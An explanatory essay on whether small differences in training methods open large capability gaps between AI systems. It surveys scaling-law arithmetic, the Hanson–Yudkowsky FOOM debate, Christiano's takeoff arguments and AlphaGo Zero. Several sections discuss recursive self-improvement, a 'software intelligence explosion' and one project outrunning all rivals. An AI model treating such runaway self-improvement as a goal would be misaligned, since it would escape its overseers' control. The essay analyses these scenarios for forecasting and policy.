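# Do small algorithmic differences produce large capability gaps between AI systems?

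## What is being compared, and why does the answer matter?

An AI system's capabilities depend on how much computation its developers use to train it, what data they train it on, and what methods they use. People who study AI progress disagree about how much each contributes. Part of the disagreement is about whether a modest difference in methods alone can make one system far more capable than another.

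Two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, show the kind of gap at issue. The research group Epoch AI notes that they took the same amount of computation to train, yet gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and random guessing gets 25%.

With computation equal, several other differences could explain why the newer model is more capable than GPT-3. It has a different internal design, and its developers could draw on five more years of work on collecting and cleaning text. They also trained it to reason through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-3's developers did not do. It may have learned partly from the outputs of larger models (distillation), in which case the comparison omits some of the computation behind its ability.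 Training material that resembled the test questions could also have helped.

### Compute, data and algorithms

A model here is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. The training program feeds data to the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

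A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, separates systems well only in the middle of its range. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above guessing, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. Two systems that both score near the bottom, or both near the top, may differ in capability much more than in score.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually estimate it for language models with a short formula:

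$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6e22 FLOP (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this formula to compare 809 models from many developers, though they had to use outside estimates of $N$ and $D$ for the large proprietary ones.

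Developers train models in two main stages. The first, pretraining, is a large run in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how success is measured. The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower is better. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

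Post-training is the later training that shapes the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, through reinforcement learning, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A harness is the software that supplies the finished model's prompts, tools and memory.

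Comparing only the pretraining of two systems can miss most of the difference in their capabilities, which may come from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

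Here, "algorithm" means any choice of method in building a model: the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), the training schedule, or the balance between model size and the amount of data. The data itself is a separate input. Much of the literature groups the two under "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI thinks this label is probably a misnomer, because most of the progress may have come from better data.

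### Three meanings of "small"

A change of method can be small because it can be written in a few sentences or lines of code, because it took little research time and few experiments to find, or because it produces little measured gain. In practice, a change that is small in one of these senses may not be small in the others, and people arguing about "small" differences often switch between them.

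In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design whose central operation fits in a few lines of code. The previous standard design for language, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer compares each token directly with the others, and in training it handles all positions at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a Transformer to perform as well. They extrapolated this figure from much smaller experiments, in which the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

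A small algorithmic change can be hard to find even when it is easy to describe. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must decide how to split it between a bigger model and more data. An influential recipe from 2020 favoured bigger models, while the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 had developers grow both equally. The correction changed one ratio, but the error was hard to see at the time. Among other reasons, the earlier work had used small models and left some parameters out of the count. Getting the ratio right meant training many models at many sizes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7 times at 2023 levels of compute, assuming developers had been following the old recipe. For many models, outsiders don't know whether they had.

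Many algorithmic changes have small effects. When Gundlach and colleagues swapped single components in and out of a small Transformer, most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules (how fast the parameters move as training goes on) made almost no difference. Most of the many proposed variants of the LSTM also brought little benefit.

Which meaning of "small" matters depends on the worry. Length matters for secrecy, because an employee can remember a one-page method after leaving the company. The cost of discovery matters for whether a poorer rival could get there first. Only the measured effect matters for the gap between two finished systems, and whether such effects arrive in a few big jumps or many small steps is disputed.

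### Measuring a difference in method

The usual yardstick starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grows. In terms of compute, a common form is

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $k$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to a series of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent $b$ of 0.093 for modern Transformers. With that value, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Returns to compute are steady, in other words, and each further step costs ten times as much as the last.

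A better method moves the curve, so that the same loss takes less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the new method reaches a certain loss with 1e21 FLOP and the old one needs 3e21, the gain is 3x. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by this gain. A developer who uses 3e21 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 9e21 FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed to do as well. This assumes the gain stays at 3x in larger runs, but the gain from some methods, called scale-dependent, changes with the size of the run.

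A gain is always specific to the two methods being compared and the measure of performance used. It can also miss useful improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point to changes that save little compute but keep large training runs from breaking down, and to others, such as FlashAttention, that shorten a run without changing the number of operations. Distillation, by contrast, can make a gain look too large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute. That is a gain of more than 30x only if the compute used to train BERT is left out, even though the method requires a trained BERT.

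The cleanest way to measure a gain is to train models with and without the change. For systems that already exist, researchers mostly have to infer it. The customary model, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out before criticising it, is

$$\text{capability} = A \times T$$

with $T$ for training compute and $A$ for the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes $A$ directly. Researchers measure capability and compute and assign whatever is left over, the residual, to algorithms, much as economists credit technology with the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Epoch AI uses its own index of model capabilities for a split of this kind. Anything the researchers failed to measure, better data included, ends up in $A$.

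Even this much is impossible without compute figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's published measurements that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs, better methods and better data could each have caused this. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP.

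### What depends on the answer

The answer matters partly because it affects competition between developers. If a short, easily found change can multiply the value of every chip a developer owns, a company or country with modest computing power might overtake a richer rival. If such changes are rare, or competitors copy them within months, the lead will go to whoever has the most compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the most capable models to compute, and think it unlikely that any firm or country could stay dominant without better access to it. Yet they also found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use compute, so method, data and luck could still matter a good deal. Companies also behave as if their methods were worth protecting. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration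 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This suggests that Anthropic believes the information is valuable, but it is only indirect evidence that the belief is correct.

Governments and companies that want to limit AI have to know whether a limit on chips, or on the size of training runs, also limits capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP, and whose drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that assumption, a run at the cap three years from now would match a run with 27 times as much compute today, and the cap would soon have to be paired with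 a ban on algorithmic research. If most algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs, the cap would work much better. Pachocki favours a limit on pretraining loss instead, which would account for improvements in pretraining methods, but Lorica reports that Anthropic has warned it would give developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning. The hardest case is progress without new chips. Some researchers expect that AI systems able to do AI research could repeatedly improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware, a "software intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no gains until there is enough training compute to exploit them, and the process stalls. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence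 counts against an explosion but guesses, from how AI companies probably measure their own progress, that the effect is small.

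## Why do some expect small changes to open large gaps, and why do others doubt it?

The argument over small differences is older than large language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky called such a jump "FOOM" and thought it could happen in weeks or hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he was a research fellow, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both men expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but they disagreed about whether one project could capture most of the gain.

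Hanson thinks the size of the gap depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of the total gain comes from a few large advances. Hanson reasons that if progress comes mostly from a few large advances, a team that finds one might jump well ahead of the others, but if it comes from many small ones, no team gets far on its own discoveries.

### Yudkowsky: better algorithms beat bigger machines

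*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the fullest case for large gaps. Yudkowsky argues that improving how a mind thinks helps more than making it bigger or faster, which in turn helps more than adding more minds. He points out that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons, and he attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms.

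Yudkowsky's most concrete illustration is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team that more than 50,000 people joined, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's count, the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov, but they could share ideas only by talking, and nobody could copy the best player's skill into the rest. The game is weaker evidence than it looks because Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussion forum, as Yudkowsky adds in a note. Kasparov's decades of practice also set him apart from the voters, and that is closer to a difference in data than in algorithm.

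A better algorithm also changes the value of hardware. Yudkowsky compares algorithmic improvement to a $1 million innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1% better, which is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. By the same logic, a modest algorithmic improvement is worth most to whoever already has the most compute. This is a reason to expect large gaps, but it doesn't favour small teams over rich ones.

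Small changes can matter most near a threshold. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, a rise of about 0.6%, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain his view of AI, not as evidence for it. He claims that an AI able to improve its own algorithms would have a multiplication factor too. If the factor were below one, each improvement would lead to a smaller one until the process died out, but above one the process would keep going. Two projects with slightly different methods could therefore get enormously different results if their factors fell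 on opposite sides of one.

For a gap to open between projects, the others must also fail to get the same improvement. In Yudkowsky's "extremely local" scenario, a few leading projects keep their research secret and have designs so different that an improvement to one doesn't work in another. The leader finds a basic algorithmic improvement that the others lack, and its seven-day lead grows until no competitor can catch up. In the opposite scenario, the designs are alike, developers sell or publish what they find, and projects that are behind catch up easily. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mostly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be very large.

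### Hanson: most of the value is in small advances

Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation has come from many small innovations, and that computer science and AI have so far followed this pattern. He allows exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by a research group that studies the future of AI, he gives the example of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its performance doesn't rise perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total. One reason is that a big idea usually needs many small supporting ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time.

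Hanson expects intelligence to follow the same pattern, with most of its value coming from many fairly specialised tools, so a new architecture would be one more tool. He wrote during the debate years that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture "deserves only small credit for recent success".

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky had doubted that an improvement to one AI system would transfer easily to others, but most of the field settled on neural networks, and then largely on the Transformer. A better Transformer therefore helps nearly everyone. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, because machine learning far surpassed it. The review also favors Hanson's emphasis on compute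 over algorithms, because deep learning took off when researchers ran neural networks on much faster chips.

The Transformer fits neither view well. It was a single advance with a very large gain, an estimated 77-fold, but Google published it, so every competitor could use it.

### Christiano: people take the easy gains early

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he observes that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody builds it first. He also argues that if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, a company that cares about the product will make it. When many well-funded teams are searching, they find the large, easy gains early, and the remaining gains are mostly small or expensive.

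Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The same essay recounts a long online argument between the two men in 2021. Yudkowsky's main reply was that progress can be smooth on some measure that people identify afterwards and still be abrupt on the measures they care about. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that flew rather than a bigger version of the last one that failed. The essay also gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

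Christiano's argument is strongest for measures that many teams already track and try to improve. It is weaker for gains that nobody has thought to look for or that are expensive to detect. For example, the recipe for splitting compute between model size and training data that Chinchilla corrected had stood for about two years, in a field with plenty of money and talent. But two years is not very long, and anyone could adopt the correction once it was public.

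Much of the 2021 argument relied on historical precedents. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cited the Industrial Revolution, computers and ships. Either side could find as many examples as it wanted to support its view, because there are so many inventions to choose from.

### The "one algorithm" argument

A systematic count would be better than chosen examples, and AI Impacts tried to make one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare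 in any technology. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it hadn't finished looking.

They then ask whether AI might be an exception. One argument they consider is that intelligence might come down to one algorithm. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps only one. If it is also very valuable, each step should bring huge progress. So if intelligence has a simple core, whoever finds it will make a great leap. Some reasons to suspect a simple core are that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly and that the mental moves Go requires might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires.

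Deep learning may also already be the one algorithm. In that case, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would more naturally lead to continuous progress.

AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones do, any given invention is unlikely to cause one. The claim that intelligence is simpler than anything people have invented so far would need a strong reason behind it, and AI Impacts knew of none. The group would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if very simple innovations also turned out to tend to cause jumps, a pattern its own search had not found.

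AI Impacts deliberately leaves the first working example of anything out of its base rate and treats it separately, because going from zero to something counts as infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. A reader commenting on Hanson's post gives the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements went into the bomb, and each alone added nothing to the yield, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. *Lumpiness*, a page on a personal wiki, draws the general lesson that capability can jump even when every insight is small, if the system needs all of them before it works.

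AI Impacts replies that a new ability important enough to matter would also show up in some broader measure that people had been improving for years, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It found that jumps in those broader measures are rare.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the old debate a new test case with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had already beaten top professionals. AlphaGo learned partly from expert human games, and it used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, with both guiding a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, no hand-designed features and no human games to learn from. It played against itself, used the results to improve its estimates of which moves win, and repeated the process. It was superhuman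 after three days and became the strongest version yet, running on four of Google's own TPU chips.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. As he understood Hanson's position, accumulated human knowledge prevents a new design from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and played better. Hanson also expected progress to depend on components from many specialised firms, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a rather simple system. Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have bet against progress that fast and lost.

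He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He also mentioned the possibility that nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero because nobody else had Google's chips, an explanation that has little to do with algorithms.

Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's estimate of how often large events happen. We learn little about the overall distribution of earthquakes from a single huge one, or about the distribution of terrorist attacks from those of September 11, 2001. Two large events in a row, he added, would be stronger evidence.

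Some invented numbers show why. Suppose lumps this big arrive at random, on average once every ten years on the ordinary view of AI and once every two years on the lumpy view. The chance of seeing at least one in a decade is then 63% on the ordinary view and 99% on the lumpy view, so seeing one raises the odds of the lumpy view by a factor of only 1.6. The chance that at least one calendar year in the decade brings two or more is about 5% on the ordinary view and 61% on the lumpy view, so seeing such a year would raise the odds by a factor of about 13.

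This is a good explanation of how often such lumps occur. It's weaker on human knowledge, because one case is enough to prove that a better method can make centuries of expertise unnecessary in at least one domain. On that point, Hanson has to rely on the difference between Go and everything else. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump and that it looked out of line with equal, smooth progress by all teams. But he said it was consistent with the previous 70 years of computing, and that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than most problems.

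Christiano was more impressed by the size of the jump than Hanson was. His best guess in 2021 was that DeepMind had ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, partly because of extra hardware. But he would expect a jump on a neglected problem, and very few people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind did. AI Impacts reasons similarly about AlphaZero, the successor that learned several games with one method. The group had not checked whether anyone had previously tried to improve performance across several games. If people had, and AlphaZero was a large jump, the group would expect more discontinuities in AI.

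### The citation test

Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that nothing seemed to count as evidence against Hanson's theory, and asked "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". Hanson responded in 2018 with a test based on citations. Bigger advances tend to be cited more, so if progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, its citations should be too.

To make the comparison, researchers need only divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, then plot the distribution. Hanson quotes a *Science* article reporting that in most disciplines the result lies on the same curve, close to a lognormal (a distribution with many low values and a long tail of high ones). If machine learning were exceptional, its top few papers would get a greater share of citations than the curve predicts. Even if the change had happened only in the previous five years, there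 would be enough papers to detect it. Hanson expected no large departure from the curve, but he didn't do the calculation in that post.

Hanson himself added an objection to the post. Citations may depend on an advance's rank within its field, not its size. Suppose the best three advances in one field are worth 100, 10 and 1, and in another field 12, 11 and 10. If researchers cite the best advance most, the next best somewhat less, and so on, the two fields will produce identical citation curves. Hanson thought this would be surprising, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies a lot between fields before he took the objection seriously.

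The objection deserves more weight than that, because a measure that gives the same result in almost every discipline may reflect how academics cite and reveal little about how discoveries differ. Hanson conceded part of this in 2019, when he said that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't capture. He had also suggested looking at the value of patents, which is closer to what matters. Citations also miss the methods that companies keep secret, which are the ones most likely to put one developer ahead of another.

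### Most advances can be small while a few supply most of the gain

"Most advances are small" and "most of the gain comes from a few advances" sound like opposite claims, but both can be true of the same list. Take ten invented advances and measure each by its compute-equivalent gain. One is worth 20x, one is worth 3x, and the other eight are worth 1.1x each. Assuming that the gains multiply, the ten together are worth

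$$20 \times 3 \times 1.1^{8} \approx 129$$

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which makes it possible to divide up the credit:

$$\log_{10} 129 \approx 1.30 + 0.48 + 0.33 = 2.11$$

The largest of the ten advances supplies 62% of the total and the top two supply 84%, leaving 16% for the eight small ones. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that most values are modest but extreme values are common enough to make up much of the sum. A lognormal distribution can also be heavy-tailed. That is why *Lumpiness* raises the possibility that citations are already lumpy, and that an ordinary degree of lumpiness would be enough for one team to leap ahead.

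How the gains are distributed across advances affects the gaps between developers, even when the total is the same. Ten equal advances of about 1.6x would also multiply to 129x, and a developer who lacked any one of them would need about 1.6 times the compute to match the others. With the heavy-tailed list, a developer who lacked the biggest advance would need 20 times the compute, while one who lacked all eight small advances would need only about 2.1 times.

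None of this refutes Hanson, who claims that small advances supply most of the value, not just that most advances are small. He is right only if there are enough small advances. In the example, it would take about 43 advances of 1.1x to match the two large ones, and 100 would supply 70% of the total. So a good part of the dispute is about how many small improvements there are for every large one, which is hard to count because many small improvements never get a name or a paper.

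### What each view predicts

The three men's arguments imply predictions about today's measurements, though they weren't written with those measurements in mind. If Yudkowsky is right, a handful of improvements should account for most of the total gain, and removing a single component should occasionally multiply the compute needed for the same performance by ten or more. Developers with equal compute should also sometimes differ greatly in what their systems can do, for as long as the better method stays secret.

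If Hanson is right, most improvement in AI capabilities should come from small innovations, and copying any single secret should close only a little of the gap between two developers. Firms with similar compute and data should usually build similarly capable systems. Patents in machine learning should also vary no more in value than patents in other fields.

Christiano expects jumps to be common on new or neglected tasks and to become rarer as investment grows. He also expects a striking system to usually have a slightly worse predecessor. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress would be strong evidence against his view if several rich companies had been working to improve that measure, but would hardly count if the benchmark had been neglected.

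Some kinds of data can't distinguish between these views. All three men can accept that most published changes do little, and that there has been a single large advance like AlphaGo Zero. The historical record is also ambiguous about gaps between developers, because when the inventors of a large advance publish it immediately, the whole field jumps forward and competitors stay close together.

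## How does a gain in efficiency become a gap in capability?

A compute-equivalent gain of 2x improves a system as much as doubling the compute would. Whether that improvement is noticeable depends on how people measure capability, so they can agree on the size of a gain and still disagree about whether it is small.

### Loss

On pretraining loss, a 2x gain looks tiny. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the Chinchilla scaling law:

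$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

By this formula, a training run of 1e21 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.29. A method worth 2x the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor of 1.7 by $2^{-0.155}$, or about 0.90, lowering the loss to 2.23. The probability the model gives the correct next token (as a geometric average) rises from 10.1% to 10.7%. In a run of 1e24 FLOP, the same 2x gain lowers the loss only from 1.90 to 1.88, because less of the loss is above the floor.

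The compute needed for larger improvements depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute with an exponent of 0.155, but about 1,700 times with an exponent of 0.093, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured in their small Transformers.

Even small differences in loss can be detected from a short text. The *Meek Models* paper calculates how many tokens an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The number is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives 44 tokens for the smaller run above and its improved version, and about 127 for the larger pair.

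An average over all tokens can also hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on correct arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1 when it learns to add. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point without the numbers, as one of their reasons for doubting that loss always tracks capability.

### Benchmark scores

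Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so researchers often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.79 to the log-odds. A 2x gain therefore adds

$$0.79 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.24$$

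which moves a score of 50% to about 56%. A gain of 41x, another figure from that regression, adds 1.27 and moves the score to about 78%. The same gains are worth fewer points near either end of the scale:

| Starting score | After a 2x gain | After a 41x gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 56% | 78% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The small increases in the bottom rows can still remove most failures. At 90%, the 41x gain cuts them from ten in a hundred to three. Someone who has to find and fix each failure would care much more about that than about the seven-point rise in the success rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this way of counting as "nines of reliability", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

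They also offer a reason for the S-shape, which extends an earlier argument by the researcher Rylan Schaeffer. Suppose that an answer takes $T$ tokens, that all of them must be right, and that each is right with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is now only the loss above the floor. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-LT}$$

When $LT$ is large, the model almost always fails, and a slightly lower loss barely helps. When $LT$ is small, the error rate is roughly $LT$, so halving the errors requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the compute. In the regression, a slope of 0.79 means that halving the errors at high scores takes only about 7.5 times the compute. The two figures needn't agree, since one comes from predicting general text and the other from answering test questions, but the large difference shows that loss is only loosely related to test performance.

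### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the whole thing, the chance of finishing is $p^n$. The longest task that a model finishes with probability $q$ is then

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

A model with a 99% success rate per step finishes half of all 69-step tasks. Raising that rate to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can finish half the time, to 138 steps. On a 500-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate about twelvefold, from 0.7% to 8%.

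People often expect small improvements to have dramatic effects because of this arithmetic, but it assumes a halved error rate, which may take a lot of compute to achieve. If errors per step fall as slowly as the loss in the Chinchilla formula, a 2x gain in compute efficiency takes the model from 69 steps to 77, and a 41x gain takes it to 123. If they fall as fast as in the benchmark regression, a 2x gain takes it to 87 steps and a 41x gain to about 246. Long tasks therefore magnify differences in accuracy, but not necessarily differences in compute efficiency.

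Real tasks also differ from the formula. An agent that notices a mistake can fix it, so one failed step need not ruin the task. Some steps are much harder than others, and a model that can't do the hardest one will fail however reliable it is on the rest.

The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long a person would take.

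Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in method could therefore extend a model's horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range and look like a breakthrough.

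### Pass marks

Some uses of AI require a minimum level of accuracy. For example, a company might let an AI system process refunds unsupervised only if it gets at least 99% of them right. With the benchmark slope above, a 2x gain would raise a system from 98.8% to 99.1%, enough to qualify. The same gain would raise a system from 95% to 96%, which is still too low. Small gains are therefore very valuable for systems just below a threshold and worthless for others, so the existence of thresholds doesn't show that small gains usually have large effects.

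For some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm may become possible once a model crosses a fixed level. Fogelson and colleagues mention reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability, or guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. The most important question is then how long the leader is alone above that level. *Meek Models* assumes that the biggest developers' effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, from better algorithms (2.8x), better chips (1.4x) and more spending (3.6x). At that pace, a competitor makes up a 2x disadvantage in about three months and a 41x disadvantage in about 17 months. A developer whose budget never grows gains only from better algorithms and chips, and would need six months to make up the 2x disadvantage and 2.7 years to make up the 41x one.

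### Contests

A slight edge in a contest can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much luck is involved. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the Elo ratings used in chess, a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player with strength 11 therefore beats one with strength 10 in 52.4% of games. A single game is close to a coin toss, but over 1,000 games the stronger player has about a 93% chance of winning more than half.

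If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on some test, the winner gets the whole contract even if the runner-up is 0.1 points behind. The gap in reward is then a poor measure of the gap in capability. Fogelson and colleagues note that the developer with the most compute can keep winning such prizes even while competitors' scores converge, because at any given date it still has some advantage, however small.

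Competition can also make small weaknesses matter more. A system that is trying to win can steer towards situations its rival handles badly, so one model might do much better than another in direct competition even if their average performance is almost the same. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their forecast of converging capabilities may fail in such settings, but add that the differences could shrink again as both sides approach perfect play.

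### Metrics with and without a ceiling

That forecast compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a leading developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap later shrinks because both models approach the same minimum loss. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader uses 70 times as much compute. After ten years the leader uses about 340,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to 0.09.

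The real-world evidence for this is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the best scores among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, and found that the gap had closed quickly. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their argument is about models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or to models trained on their own output.

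Three of the same researchers returned to the question with Fogelson and Brown in 2026 and found that the answer depends on the metric. They call a metric "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero even though one's effective compute grows exponentially faster:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0 \quad \text{for all } b > a > 1$$

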